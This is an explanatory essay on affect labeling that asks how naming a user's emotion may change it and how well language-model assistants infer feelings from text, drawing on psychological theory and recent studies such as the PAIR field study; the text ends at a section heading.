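# How conversational assistants should name users' emotions when naming may change them

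## What it means to name a feeling, and why the name may change it

Affect labeling means putting a feeling into words. Psychologists are interested in it because the words may change the feeling as well as describe it. Someone who says "I'm anxious" before an interview, or who hears a friend say it for them, may feel somewhat different afterwards. This now matters to people who build conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users tell these systems about their bad days, and each reply either names the feeling or leaves it unnamed.

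Suppose a user writes this:

> "My sister got the job I applied for too. I congratulated her, then sat in my car for an hour."

The message contains no emotion word. An assistant could reply in at least five ways:

- A flat statement: "You're jealous."
- A tentative guess: "I wonder if you're feeling a bit jealous. Is that right?"
- An open question: "What were you feeling while you sat there?"
- A menu: "Was it jealousy, disappointment, embarrassment, some mix of those, or something else?"
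- A reply that names no feeling: "You'd applied for it too, and you still congratulated her."

The flat statement and the guess each contain an offered label, an emotion word that the assistant supplies. The open question invites an elicited label, a word that the user has to find. With a menu the assistant supplies the words, but the user may choose among them, combine them or turn them all down. The reply that names no feeling keeps to what happened, though it isn't quite neutral: "still" gives the user credit for doing something difficult, which is already an interpretation. (Psychologists would often say "envy" for wanting what a sister has and keep "jealousy" for the fear of losing someone to a rival. In conversation most people say "jealous" for both.)

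### Affect, emotion and reappraisal

Scientists have no agreed definition of "emotion". Lindquist, Gendron and Satpute acknowledge this in *Language and emotion*, and use the word for states such as anger, fear or sadness that a language has a category word for, and that a person experiences as a coordinated pattern of bodily changes, thoughts and behavior in a certain kind of situation. Affect is the simpler state, pleasant or unpleasant, calm or stirred-up, that a person is in before they sort it into a particular emotion. Some writers also use "affect" for moods, attitudes and emotions, but the narrow sense is more useful here because it allows for a feeling that does not yet have a name.

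Researchers describe affect with rating scales. Valence measures how pleasant the state is, and arousal measures how activated the person is. Many researchers use only these two. A third scale, dominance, measures how much in control the person feels, which helps to separate states such as anger and fear. Both are unpleasant and highly activated, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. Dominance is similar to "potency", which the psychologist Charles Osgood used, alongside evaluation and activity, to describe what emotion words connote.

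The user in the car is presumably low on valence. Dominance is probably low too, since they can do nothing about the employer's decision. Arousal could be high or low, because someone who spends an hour in a parked car might have a racing heart or no energy to turn the key.

Affect also need not be about anything. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, distinguish free-floating affect from affect that a person attributes to a cause. They note that the attribution can be wrong, as when coffee raises someone's arousal and they attribute the feeling to whatever is in front of them. The user's message strongly implies that the sister's news explains the hour in the car, but the news may explain only part of it if the user had also slept badly.

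Reappraisal means changing how one feels by changing how one interprets the situation. If the user came to think "they had one opening and two good candidates", and felt better for it, that would be reappraisal. Someone who reappraises is trying to feel differently, whereas affect labeling only requires finding a word. The two can overlap. Lindquist and colleagues give the example of someone on top of a skyscraper who decides that the feeling is excitement, not fright. That person has reinterpreted the situation, and may well have done so by swapping one emotion word for another.

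### Three accounts of how words relate to feelings

Basic-emotion theorists hold that a small set of emotions evolved because each helped our ancestors with a recurring problem. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) argues that each of these emotions has its own signal, physiology and typical triggers, and that they share features including rapid onset, short duration and arriving unbidden. On this view, a person automatically evaluates an event, and the body, face and feeling respond together. A person who then names the emotion is reporting a state that was already there.

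The theory is less rigid than it can sound. Ekman and Cordaro's *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) treats a term like "anger" as the name of a family of related states, and accepts that experience helps form the responses. According to van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger's *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (2023), nearly all these theorists accept happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust as basic, and more complex emotions build on those. Jealousy isn't on the list, which complicates the case of the user in the car. A basic-emotion theorist can say fairly precisely what would make "afraid" a correct report, but it is harder to do so for "jealous", since the word may cover a blend of emotions.

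Appraisal theorists hold that emotion depends mainly on how the person evaluates the event. In a brief summary of this view, West and colleagues, who favor the rival constructionist view, give two standard examples: sadness follows from judging that one has lost something important, and fear from judging that one is in danger. Other judgments concern who caused the event, whether it helps or blocks the person's goals, and whether they can control it. So the same hiring decision can produce different emotions. A user who thinks "I'd been counting on that job" should feel sad, one who thinks "she got it because she knows the manager" should feel angry, and one who thinks "I'm always the one who fails" might feel ashamed. Ekman also includes appraisal, but in his account it triggers a response that evolution has prepared. For appraisal theorists, the pattern of judgments determines which emotion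 occurs. Neither camp usually treats the evaluation as verbal.

Constructionists think that people make emotions out of ingredients that are not themselves emotional. The best-known version is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, formerly called conceptual act theory. In this theory, roughly, the brain registers the state of the body as affect and takes in sights and sounds. It then uses concepts of emotions, such as "fear", which the person has built up from experience and from other people, to predict what these sensations mean in the present setting. When the brain treats them as an instance of fear, the person feels afraid. Constructionists call this step categorization.

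West and colleagues give the example of a hiker who sees a brown object across the path. While the hiker cannot tell what it is, the hiker's state may be merely unpleasant and activated. If the brain predicts a snake, and the hiker associates snakes with fear, the state becomes fear. A herpetologist looking for specimens might make the same prediction and feel excited.

Words matter to emotion concepts because instances of the same emotion can look so different. Someone in a rage may punch, run away, cry or smile. *The role of language in emotion* (Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, 2015) describes the word "anger" as the "glue" that holds such instances together in one concept, both when a child first learns it and when an adult later uses it to make sense of a pounding heart. The person doesn't have to say the word or even think it. This is one constructionist view, and some other constructionists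 see no special role for language. The paper doesn't claim that emotions are unreal. It compares an emotion to table salt, which forms from sodium and chlorine and has properties that neither element has alone.

This dispute is unresolved. Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two most prominent theories by proposing that basic-emotion theory explains emotion and constructed-emotion theory explains feeling. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that this split misrepresents their theory and that the two approaches rest on irreconcilable assumptions. Van Heijst's group restated its position in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, adding that both sides agree that these states guide action to keep the individual alive and well. Constructionism also has a weakness. As *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical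 understanding* points out, scientists know too little about the brain's computations to examine directly how the brain would construct an emotion.

### When the word is plausible but wrong

Designers have to make a choice before this argument is settled, and the accounts differ on a mistake that assistants are bound to make. Suppose the user is staying in the car because they are disappointed. They wanted the job, and they would feel much the same if a stranger had got it. The assistant replies, "You're jealous," which fits the facts in the message but is wrong. Ekman and Barrett were not writing about chatbots, so what follows is an inference from their positions.

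If the basic-emotion theorists are right, the disappointment existed before the assistant replied, "jealous" is a misreading of it, and the feeling should run its course despite the wrong name. The user may object, or may go along with the word out of politeness, in which case what they say doesn't match what they feel. Being called jealous could also set off a new emotion, such as anger at the assistant. The theory doesn't rule out that words calm or inflame an emotion once it exists. Many researchers on emotion regulation assume something similar, treating the processes that generate an emotion as separate from those that later adjust it. But a basic-emotion theorist would not expect disappointment to turn into jealousy because somebody supplied the word.

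An appraisal theorist would ask how the reply changes the user's view of the event. Disappointment is about losing the job, while jealousy is about the sister having it. A user who accepts the suggestion of jealousy may start to dwell on the sister's success and whether she deserved it, and this change in evaluation should change the emotion too. A user who hears "jealous" but keeps thinking about the lost job should feel no more jealous than before. It also seems that a reply can change a feeling without naming it. "So she has it and you don't" contains no emotion word, but it draws the same comparison and should have about the same effect on the user.

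Constructionists who give language a role in emotion have the most reason to worry. The user is in an unpleasant state that they may not have categorized yet, the concept of jealousy fits the situation well, and the assistant has just suggested it. The user may then categorize the state as jealousy and feel jealous from then on. The concept would also bring expectations, perhaps resentment and an urge to ignore the sister's next call.

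This view also makes it harder to say why "jealous" was the wrong word. If the user had already settled on disappointment, the word misdescribed what they felt. Otherwise, they felt something unpleasant that several concepts could have fitted, and the objection has to be that another word would have suited their bodily state and circumstances better, or would have had better effects.

It is unclear how inaccurate a label can be and still change a feeling. *"Putting Feelings into Words" or "Putting Words into Feelings"?* (Zhu, 2024), a student's position paper, proposes that a label leads the brain to predict certain bodily signals, which it then checks against the signals it receives. When they disagree, the brain may drop the prediction, so that someone who says "angry" while their body is relaxed gradually becomes calmer. But the disagreement may also draw attention to the feeling and so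 strengthen it. A user who is told they sound "jealous" might therefore dismiss the word, or might spend the evening checking whether it is true. This is speculation, but it suggests that a label could make a feeling worse even when the user rejects it, a possibility that simpler predictions miss.

The name may also change the emotion more slowly, through other people. Parkinson (2023) argues that emotion words, besides naming existing mental states, affect how people see their own emotions and therefore how they act them out, and that speakers use these words to influence how others view a situation. A user who has accepted the word "jealous" might send the sister a cooler message than they otherwise would, get a cool reply, and by the weekend have a grievance they did not have in the car.

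### Four effects that are easy to confuse

"Naming a feeling changes it" can mean several things, and a reply may have one of these effects without the others.

Naming a feeling may change only its intensity. The user is still disappointed after the reply, but less than before, or more. When people say that talking helps, they usually mean that it makes the feeling less intense.

Naming a feeling may change which emotion the user feels, so that disappointment gives way to jealousy, possibly at the same strength. A scale that measures only unpleasantness could miss this change entirely, since both emotions are unpleasant. The three accounts differ most sharply on this kind of change. Some users may be easier to sway than others, plausibly because people differ in emotional granularity, which is how finely a person tells apart feelings of the same kind.

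Or the name may change how easily the feeling shifts later. Suppose a friend remarks that evening that losing out once doesn't predict much about the next application. A name might make it easier for the user to see it that way, by giving reappraisal a definite target. It might also make it harder, if naming fixes one interpretation and crowds out others. *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy* (Ariely, Mokady and colleagues, 2026) discusses this hypothesis, called crystallization. A feeling could be milder just after the reply and still be more stubborn by the evening.

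Finally, the reply may change what the user reports without changing the feeling. A user might say "yeah, jealous, I guess" because the word was on the screen and correcting it would take effort. Researchers use the term "suggestion effect" for the part of a change in reported feeling that comes from being told what one supposedly feels. That part may include a real change in the feeling, or the user may only be repeating the assistant's word.

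A single question may not distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the user rates their jealousy at 2 out of 7 before the assistant's reply and at 5 after it. Mild jealousy may have grown, disappointment may have become jealousy, or the user may have felt the same throughout but adopted a new description. The rating also doesn't show whether the friend's remark that evening will do any good.

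## Reading a user's feeling from text

The user in the car never says what they feel, so any emotion word in the assistant's reply has to come from the model. A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next word or fragment is, given the conversation so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. If the reply so far is "It sounds like you're feeling", then "jealous", "hurt" and "disappointed" are all fairly probable, because the people who wrote the model's training text used such words after similar stories, and because developers then trained the model further towards replies that people rated well.

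Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models infer emotions from text in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*. They gave models short descriptions of situations, added the words "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words. Words that were probable in the same situations formed a tree, with specific emotions such as optimism under broad ones such as joy. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the trees became more elaborate as the models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest model also read scenarios that GPT-4o had written to imply one of the 135 words without using it. It identified the intended word 15% of the time and the correct one of six broad emotion groups 87% of the time. Since nobody had lived through these scenarios, the figures measure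 agreement between two models.

Small models also seem to separate good feelings from bad ones more sharply than they separate one bad feeling from another. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) examined the internal states of seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When they grouped these states without using emotion labels, the clearest split was roughly between positive and negative comments, though a simple classifier could recover much finer distinctions. Larger models may organize emotions differently.

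### The PAIR field study

To find out how often users would agree with a model's reading of their emotions, researchers have to ask them how they feel before the model's answer can influence them. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* with a companion app called PAIR, which 19 adults in the United States used for 14 days. The participants were 18 to 33 years old, mostly familiar with AI, and not in psychological or psychiatric treatment. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each.

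In each session, the participant described something that had happened, by typing or speaking, and then rated their own valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same three ratings from the text. The app withheld the estimate until the participant had submitted their ratings, so it could not influence these ratings. A guided conversation of about ten turns followed, and then a second set of ratings.

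The model's instructions took it through several appraisals: what the event meant to the person, what they had wanted, how far events had differed from that, who was responsible, and how well the person could cope. The model also had a background interview with the participant, one earlier event with the participant's own ratings, and a running summary of past sessions. An assistant talking to a user for the first time has none of this background.

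| Scale | Correlation with self-report | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .669 | 1.196 |
| Dominance | .538 | 1.299 |
| Arousal | .236 | 1.651 |

(Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, a shorter paper on the same deployment, give the valence correlation as .681, with the same average error.)

Going by the squared correlations, the model's estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the valence ratings, 29% in dominance and less than 6% in arousal. The correlations pool all the sessions, so they partly reflect differences between people, such as one participant being more cheerful than another throughout, and may overstate how well the model followed a single person from one event to the next. The model's average error of 1.2 points is less impressive given that a crude method that averages ratings of individual words was off by only 1.68 on valence. The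 same Claude model without the appraisal steps was off by 1.33, so most of the improvement over word averaging came from the model's general reading ability.

The model was weakest on arousal. Even when the researchers reduced the scale to "high" or "low", it agreed with participants 62% of the time, where chance would have given 55%. They note that the app turned speech into text and discarded the tone of voice, and suggest that tone could help. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested models on recorded monologues whose speakers had rated themselves. WavLM, a small model that works from sound, agreed moderately with outside observers about arousal (.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with the speakers (.03). The observers' ratings didn't match the speakers' either. People can apparently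 sound calm when they don't feel calm, and in those cases tone of voice won't help.

Eight of the 19 participants said that PAIR got the general direction of a feeling right but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Some changed how they wrote as a result. A participant who found her emotions taken "way too extreme" softened her wording so that PAIR wouldn't amplify it, while another, who found its readings too flat, learned to state how strongly she felt. After a week, the model was interpreting text that these users had adjusted to suit it.

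Yet the arousal estimates were slightly too low on average, by 0.13 points. Perhaps the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, or perhaps the exaggeration was in the wording of the replies. An emotion's strength also differs from arousal, since someone can be intensely sad and barely able to move. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the exaggeration may be in the wording. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to use exaggerated emotional language when asked to reason in writing about what an event had meant to the person in it. When the researchers gave the models this reasoning as input, all six became worse at picking the person's negative emotions.

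The PAIR participants liked some readings very much. Fourteen of the 19 described times when the companion inferred a feeling, or its cause, that they hadn't put into words. One said it could identify what she felt, and why, when she had no words for it herself. Another valued its remark that "saying goodbye can still make you feel sad" after an otherwise happy occasion. These may be the companion's best readings, or the participants may have had no settled view and adopted the one it offered. The ratings don't show which, because a participant can report low valence without having any idea that the feeling is sadness about a goodbye.

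Participants wrote only 44 corrections, in 4% of sessions. The app asked for one only when a participant rated its understanding at 4 or below out of 7. Fifteen were about the direction, strength or tone of the emotion, eight about the situation, eight about something the companion had forgotten or misremembered, and six about the kind of help it gave. In the other seven, participants said they couldn't judge.

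Many corrections didn't last. Six participants said that the companion took their feedback into account, but nine said that it lost their corrections or that they eventually stopped making them. One had to correct it "two or three times" before it improved. This may be partly because the app's memory was a summary of at most 150 words, which the app updated after the evening session and which kept only the two most recent corrections. If a user said on Monday "it isn't jealousy, I just wanted the job", the assistant could call them jealous again by Thursday.

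The most important result for designers is that feeling understood was almost uncorrelated with numerical accuracy. Participants rated the companion's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average. If accuracy had produced this feeling, errors and ratings should have been clearly negatively correlated. The correlations were −.014 for valence, .029 for arousal and .101 for dominance. However, 96% of the understanding ratings were 5 or higher, and so little variation makes a relationship difficult to detect. Participants also never saw the numerical estimates. In interviews, they mentioned that the companion asked clarifying questions and acknowledged their feelings before it gave advice.

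*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. GPT-5 was among the best of nine models at identifying emotions in written scenarios, but when judges compared the models' supportive conversations, it ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. A high satisfaction score is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has identified its users' emotions correctly.

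### From ratings to words

The scales aren't enough to identify what the user in the car feels, because envy, shame and grief are all unpleasant and can all come with a sense of having little control. To distinguish them, a model has to choose a word for the feeling, and researchers have tested this separately.

Sun and colleagues collected 1,000 accounts of recent events from people who then chose words for what they had felt. Those who reported negative feelings chose more than three negative words on average. For half of the accounts, five outside readers also guessed what the writer had felt. The researchers scored guesses from 0 to 1, penalizing both wrong and missed words. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored .64, GPT-5.2 .63 and the human readers .56. On positive emotions, the human readers scored .62, GPT-5.2 .56 and Claude .49, although the models were about level with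 the humans under other ways of averaging. The models often missed hope and gratitude. If the user in the car is also a little proud of their sister, a model might well miss it.

The models had most trouble with three appraisals: who was responsible for the event, how much control the person had, and how certain the situation was. Shame and envy differ largely in the first, since shame involves blaming oneself and envy need not.

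People aren't very accurate at identifying a writer's emotions from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then compared those labels with outsiders' guesses. Human annotators scored .32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and .28 if they differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged .40. Newer models may do better, but the low human scores suggest that much of the difficulty is that text often doesn't contain enough information to identify one feeling.

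Predicting the exact emotion word is harder still. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) took Reddit posts in which writers had stated their own feelings, hid the emotion words, and asked models to fill them in. The writers had used 251 different words. GPT-4o found the exact one 31% of the time, and 36% when first shown four similar posts with the answers. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with only 125 million parameters, scored 32%, perhaps because it was built to fill in missing words, so its score partly reflects that skill. Many wrong answers were close in meaning, such as "grateful" for "thankful". GPT-4o and two other large models also often weakened the feeling, writing "angry" where the person had written "furious". The PAIR participants had complained of exaggeration, so not all models exaggerate in all tasks.

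The researchers then showed three emotion experts 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word differed substantially from the writer's, giving them both words without saying which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times. They often chose the model's word because it was more specific or fitted the textbook definition better. But they couldn't know what the writer had felt, so their votes measure how plausible a word looks to an expert. A model's word can therefore look at least as plausible as the writer's own, even when the two differ substantially.

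Scores fall much further in live conversation. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 people hold 200 conversations with chatbots and tag their own emotions as they went. Eleven other models then predicted the tags, and ten, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between .13 and .14 for exact matches. The task was hard because tagging was optional and the tags came from a standard list of 20 words that includes "ashamed" but not "sad", "envious" or "disappointed". Even with partial credit for near misses, the models did worse with participants who had a mental health diagnosis (.20) than with the others (.31). Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the gap could reflect a few individuals, but it deserves a larger study because a wrong reading may harm these users most.

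### Cultural differences

How accurately a model reads emotion also depends on where the user comes from. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) gave six models 5,250 short accounts of emotional events from people in 15 countries. The models chose among seven emotions while playing a person from each country in turn. GPT-4o was right about three times in four overall, but its average fell as low as 62% for China and Zambia, the countries where it did worst. The writer's country made more difference than the country of the person the model was playing. The models did about as well on accounts from Malawi as on those from Austria, so the gap wasn't simply between Western and non-Western writers. All six models often confused guilt with shame.

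The accounts date from the 1990s and came mostly from students. The models were given English translations, so part of the difference may be due to the translators. Lv and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. When a character in a scenario hid a feeling, GPT-5 chose the experts' answer 58% of the time in Chinese and 32% in English, although the scenarios were supposedly the same.

Telling a model about a user's background may only bring out a stereotype. When Okawa and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B answer as an Asian person, it tended to relabel anger, fear and sadness as shame. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports that several models, including the small GPT-4o-mini, also assigned shame more often to people from Asia-Pacific countries. If the user in the car mentioned growing up in Seoul, an assistant might become more likely to call the feeling shame, even though nothing about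 the hour in the car had changed. However, Li and colleagues found that adding writers' demographic details improved the models' guesses marginally.

### What would make a label correct

All the tests with real people treat the person's own label as the right answer, but the user in the car may not have a label yet. Envy fits the message, because the sister has what the user wanted. Shame fits if the user took the news to mean that they weren't good enough, and grief fits if they had begun to imagine their life in that job. If naming partly shapes the feeling, one of these labels may become right only after somebody says it.

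In the essay *Self-Interpreting Animals* (1985), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that how people understand their feelings is part of what they feel, so a person who describes a feeling in a new way may come to feel differently. He also thinks some descriptions are worse than others, because an interpretation can be shallow or self-deceiving, and can distort what matters to the person.

Giovanna Colombetti's *What Language Does to Feelings* (2009) distinguishes several things words can do: report a feeling, clarify it, intensify it, help to constitute it, or bring about a new one. "Correct" means something different in each case. A report is true or false, while a clarification can be better or worse. If an assistant uses the word "envy" and this brings about envy in the user, the description becomes true, but that doesn't show that the assistant read the user well.

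A designer could judge an emotion label by at least four standards: whether it matches how users describe the feeling when no label has been suggested to them, whether they agree with it on reflection, whether it stays the same over several days, and whether it fits what they do.

The PAIR study used the first, which has the great advantage that the assistant can't have influenced the answer. But it misses feelings that the user can't yet describe, and many participants valued help with those most. Suppose the user, before seeing any reply, says "awful, sort of heavy" and rates valence, arousal and dominance all at 2 or 3. That answer would be strong evidence against "furious", but it would fit shame and grief equally well and wouldn't rule out envy.

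A user who reflects on a suggested emotion can recognize a feeling that their first report missed, and say, "Yes, it was envy." But people often go along with what a machine tells them they feel, and reflection may also draw them towards an outsider's view. In the recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers who rated themselves just after talking agreed only modestly with observers about valence (.35). In a second collection, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement was much higher (.78). The second group was acting, which may explain the difference, but watching themselves may also have led them to describe their feelings as an outsider would.

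Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) suggests how to tell a good endorsement from a poor one. Moran argues that people normally have authority about their own minds because they usually learn their attitudes by making up their minds about the world, not by gathering evidence about themselves. In one of his examples, an analyst convinces a patient that she feels betrayed by someone. She accepts the evidence, but when she considers whether that person did betray her, she can't say that they did. The user in the car would be in her position if they said, "I sat there for an hour, so I suppose I must be envious." If they instead said, "She has the job I wanted, and I mind more because it's her," they would be giving a reason for envy that they actually hold, and an assistant should give that answer more weight.

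Requiring a label to stay the same over days would filter out answers that a user gave from politeness or tiredness. If the user says "envy" on Monday and again, unprompted, on Friday, the word probably meant something to them. But a wrong label could also pass this test, because crystallization, if it happens, would produce the same stability. An assistant with a memory can produce it too. One PAIR participant found that the companion treated an event from three days earlier as current, even after a correction. A correct label may also fail the test, since grief on Monday can become mild regret by Friday.

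A user's actions are harder to fake. An envious user might avoid hearing about the sister's first week or feel a little pleased if it goes badly. An ashamed one might hide the rejection from friends and stop applying for jobs, and a grieving one might keep rereading the job advertisement. But many actions, such as not phoning the sister, fit all three emotions, and the assistant learns of an action only if the user mentions it. And if Parkinson is right that emotion words affect how people act, the user's actions aren't independent of the label either.

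The unanchored self-report should be the first standard for judging how well a model reads people, because a label can meet the other three just by influencing the user's thinking. The others are useful as later checks if the assistant asks an open question and doesn't repeat its own word. When the standards support different words, more than one may be right. People in the study by Sun and colleagues typically chose several, and the user in the car could feel envy, shame and grief within the same hour. From the message alone, an assistant can be fairly confident that the user felt bad and had little say in the outcome. PAIR had much more information about its users, but its estimates were still off by more than a point on both of those scales.

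## Deciding whether to name the feeling at all

An assistant that has correctly guessed a user's feeling doesn't have to name it. The best reason to do so is that, in experiments, people reacted less strongly to something unpleasant when they put the emotion into words. The effect is probably real but small, and most of the experiments had little in common with a conversation.

### Experiments in which labeling calms

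The best-known evidence is a brain-imaging study by Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues (2007), *Putting Feelings Into Words*. They showed 30 people photographs of faces, most of them frightened or angry. In one task, participants chose which of two words, such as "angry" or "scared", fitted the face, and in another they chose which of two names fitted the person's gender. Both tasks involve reading two words and picking one, so a difference in brain activity between them should come from dealing with the emotion.

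The researchers focused on the amygdala, a brain region that responds to emotional pictures, among other things. It was less active when participants chose emotion words than when they chose names or only looked at a face. Only the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which seems to help people hold back responses, was more active with emotion words than with names. Participants with a larger increase there tended to have a larger drop in the amygdala. The researchers suggested that finding a word for an emotion engages the prefrontal region, which then quiets the amygdala. That is plausible, but a correlation across 30 people can't show that one region controls the other.

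Lower amygdala activity also doesn't show whether people felt better. *Subjective Responses to Emotional Stimuli During Labeling, Reappraisal, and Distraction* (Lieberman, Inagaki and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies with students that tested this. Participants saw each picture for five seconds. On some trials they just watched, and on others they chose which of two words fitted the picture. They then rated on a nine-point scale how distressed they had felt or, in the fourth study, how pleasurable the picture had been.

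| Study | Rating | Watching | Choosing a word | Another strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 people) | Distress | 6.64 | 6.25 | None |
| 2 (31 people) | Distress | 6.03 | 5.81 | Reappraisal: 5.24 |
| 3 (25 people) | Distress | 5.73 | 5.49 | Distraction: 5.45 |
| 4 (22 women) | Pleasure | 6.34 | 6.02 | Reappraisal: 3.50 |

Choosing a word reduced the feeling in all four studies, by between 0.2 and 0.4 points. It worked about as well as thinking about something else. Reappraisal reduced the feeling more, but the researchers had told participants in that condition to decrease their emotion, and some may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted.

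The comparison in these studies is weaker than in the imaging study. People who only watched had no words to read and no choice to make, so the researchers acknowledge that any task with words might have lowered their distress. The words also weren't always emotion words. For a picture of someone crying, the options might be "crying" and "bomb".

Surprisingly, people expected labeling to be more distressing than only watching, although participants reported less distress when they labeled. In the first study, another 16 people read descriptions of the trials and predicted distress of 6.94 when choosing a word and 5.72 when only watching. In the second study, 23 participants made predictions just after doing the task themselves, and they still expected labeling to be worse (6.36 against 5.64). The exact numbers don't mean much, because people imagined only a couple of trials of each kind.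 But if participants believed that labeling would upset them, they probably weren't reporting less distress to please the researchers.

### Regulation without trying

Lieberman's group concluded that labeling is an "incidental" form of emotion regulation. Someone telling a friend about their week may name a feeling only to describe it, and feel calmer as a side effect. Jared Torre's dissertation *How Putting Feelings into Words Reduces Our Emotional Experiences* similarly calls labeling "implicit" emotion regulation because it may not feel like regulation. Labeling can still take effort, since the person has to find a word.

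If this is right, users can benefit from naming a feeling without wanting to calm down or believing that naming helps, and they may be poor judges of whether it helps them. If an assistant asked "Would it help to put a name to this?", someone whom naming would have calmed slightly might say "no". Similarly, a low rating for a reply that names a feeling doesn't prove that the reply did harm.

The wrong predictions show that people don't expect the effect, but they don't explain how it works, and Torre describes the mechanisms as poorly understood. Labeling also doesn't always calm people. The 2011 paper notes that rumination, or going over a distressing event again and again, usually makes distress worse, even though it can involve plenty of words. The researchers' best guess is that abstract, detached language dampens a feeling, while vivid language that recreates the scene revives it. On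 that view, "that sounds disappointing" is safer than a sympathetic description of the sister's face as she broke the news.

### Spiders and Twitter

In *Feelings Into Words* (2012), Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske tested labeling on a real fear. They repeatedly exposed 88 people who were afraid of spiders to a live one, according to UCLA's announcement on PsyPost, *That giant tarantula is terrifying, but I'll touch it* (2012). One group put their feelings into words during the exposure, another reappraised, a third distracted themselves, and a fourth had only the exposure.

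A week later, the participants met a different spider in a different setting. The labeling group had a weaker skin conductance response, a measure of sweating, than the other groups. They also went marginally closer to the spider than the distraction group. But they reported just as much fear as everyone else, so labeling apparently changed how their bodies reacted but may not have changed how afraid they felt.

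Participants who used more anxiety and fear words during the exposure improved more. This could mean that more labeling works better, or that people who talked more about their fear were also more engaged in the exercise.

These participants already knew what they felt. In the Association for Psychological Science's version of the announcement, one of the researchers says that people with a spider phobia who call themselves terrified are "not learning something new". The user in the car might learn something new if they haven't yet settled on a word for their feeling.

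In *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?*, Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018) searched the posts of 665,081 Twitter users and found 109,943 statements such as "I feel so sad" or "I'm feeling great". They used software to score the tone of each person's other posts from six hours before the statement to six hours after it. The tone worsened for about an hour before a negative statement and returned to normal within about ten minutes afterwards. After a positive statement, the tone took nearly an hour to settle.

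The quick recovery fits the idea that naming a bad feeling eases it, but there are other explanations. People may post "I feel awful" when the feeling is at its worst, in which case it would have eased anyway. The study had no comparison group of people who felt equally bad and didn't say so. The researchers also excluded anyone who made a second such statement within 48 hours, which may have removed some people who kept feeling bad. Kind replies to the public posts could also have helped.

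The change was also tiny. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researchers' fitted curve for the negative group dips from about 0.10 to about 0.08. Even at the lowest point, the average post was mildly positive.

### Labeling a picture and labeling one's own trouble

In the 2007 and 2011 studies, people labeled what was in a picture, and the researchers had put the right answer on the screen. Lieberman's group acknowledged in 2011 that this differs from daily life, where the benefits of putting feelings into words usually come from people talking about their own. They also noted that when people label their own feelings from a list, the right word may not be on it.

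A second gap matters more for assistants. In all of these experiments, the person with the feeling chose or produced the word, so none tested what happens when somebody else says "you're disappointed". An assistant's label might have the same effect, particularly if the user considers the word and agrees with it.

In *The common and distinct neural bases of affect labeling and reappraisal* (2014), Burklund, Creswell and colleagues asked participants to label their own feelings while looking at unpleasant pictures. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated their unpleasant feelings at 1.96 when labeling, 2.24 when only observing and 1.75 when reappraising. So labeling seems to reduce unpleasant feelings even when people label their own emotions rather than someone else's.

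*Affect labeling* (Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory, 2022) examines when naming a feeling reduces distress. In the first experiment, 63 people looked at very unpleasant pictures and chose which of two labels better described their feelings. They reported less distress than on control trials, where they chose a colored frame instead. It made no difference whether they chose the label during the picture, immediately after it or ten seconds later.

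The second experiment, with 79 people, added milder pictures. Labeling again reduced distress for the intense pictures, but it increased distress for the milder ones. The researchers had considered this possibility beforehand, because other studies suggest venting can intensify a feeling. Alternatively, people busy choosing a word may distinguish less sharply between pictures, which would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle. The differences were modest, and I would want the result repeated before relying on it.

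Still, if the finding holds up, it weakens the case for naming emotions in ordinary conversation. Most of what people tell an assistant about a bad day is closer in intensity to the milder pictures than to the intense ones. A user who is slightly annoyed about a late train could become more annoyed by naming the annoyance.

Not every study finds that labeling helps, even with unpleasant pictures. *Affect labeling of discrete negative emotions as a mechanism of emotion regulation* (Knowles, 2017) used images meant to cause fear, disgust or sadness, and measured both participants' reports and their bodily responses. Seeing more of the images reduced participants' reactions, and labeling did not reduce them further. In some cases, words unrelated to the emotion worked better than related ones, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from finding the right word for the feeling.

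### When labeling first raises the response

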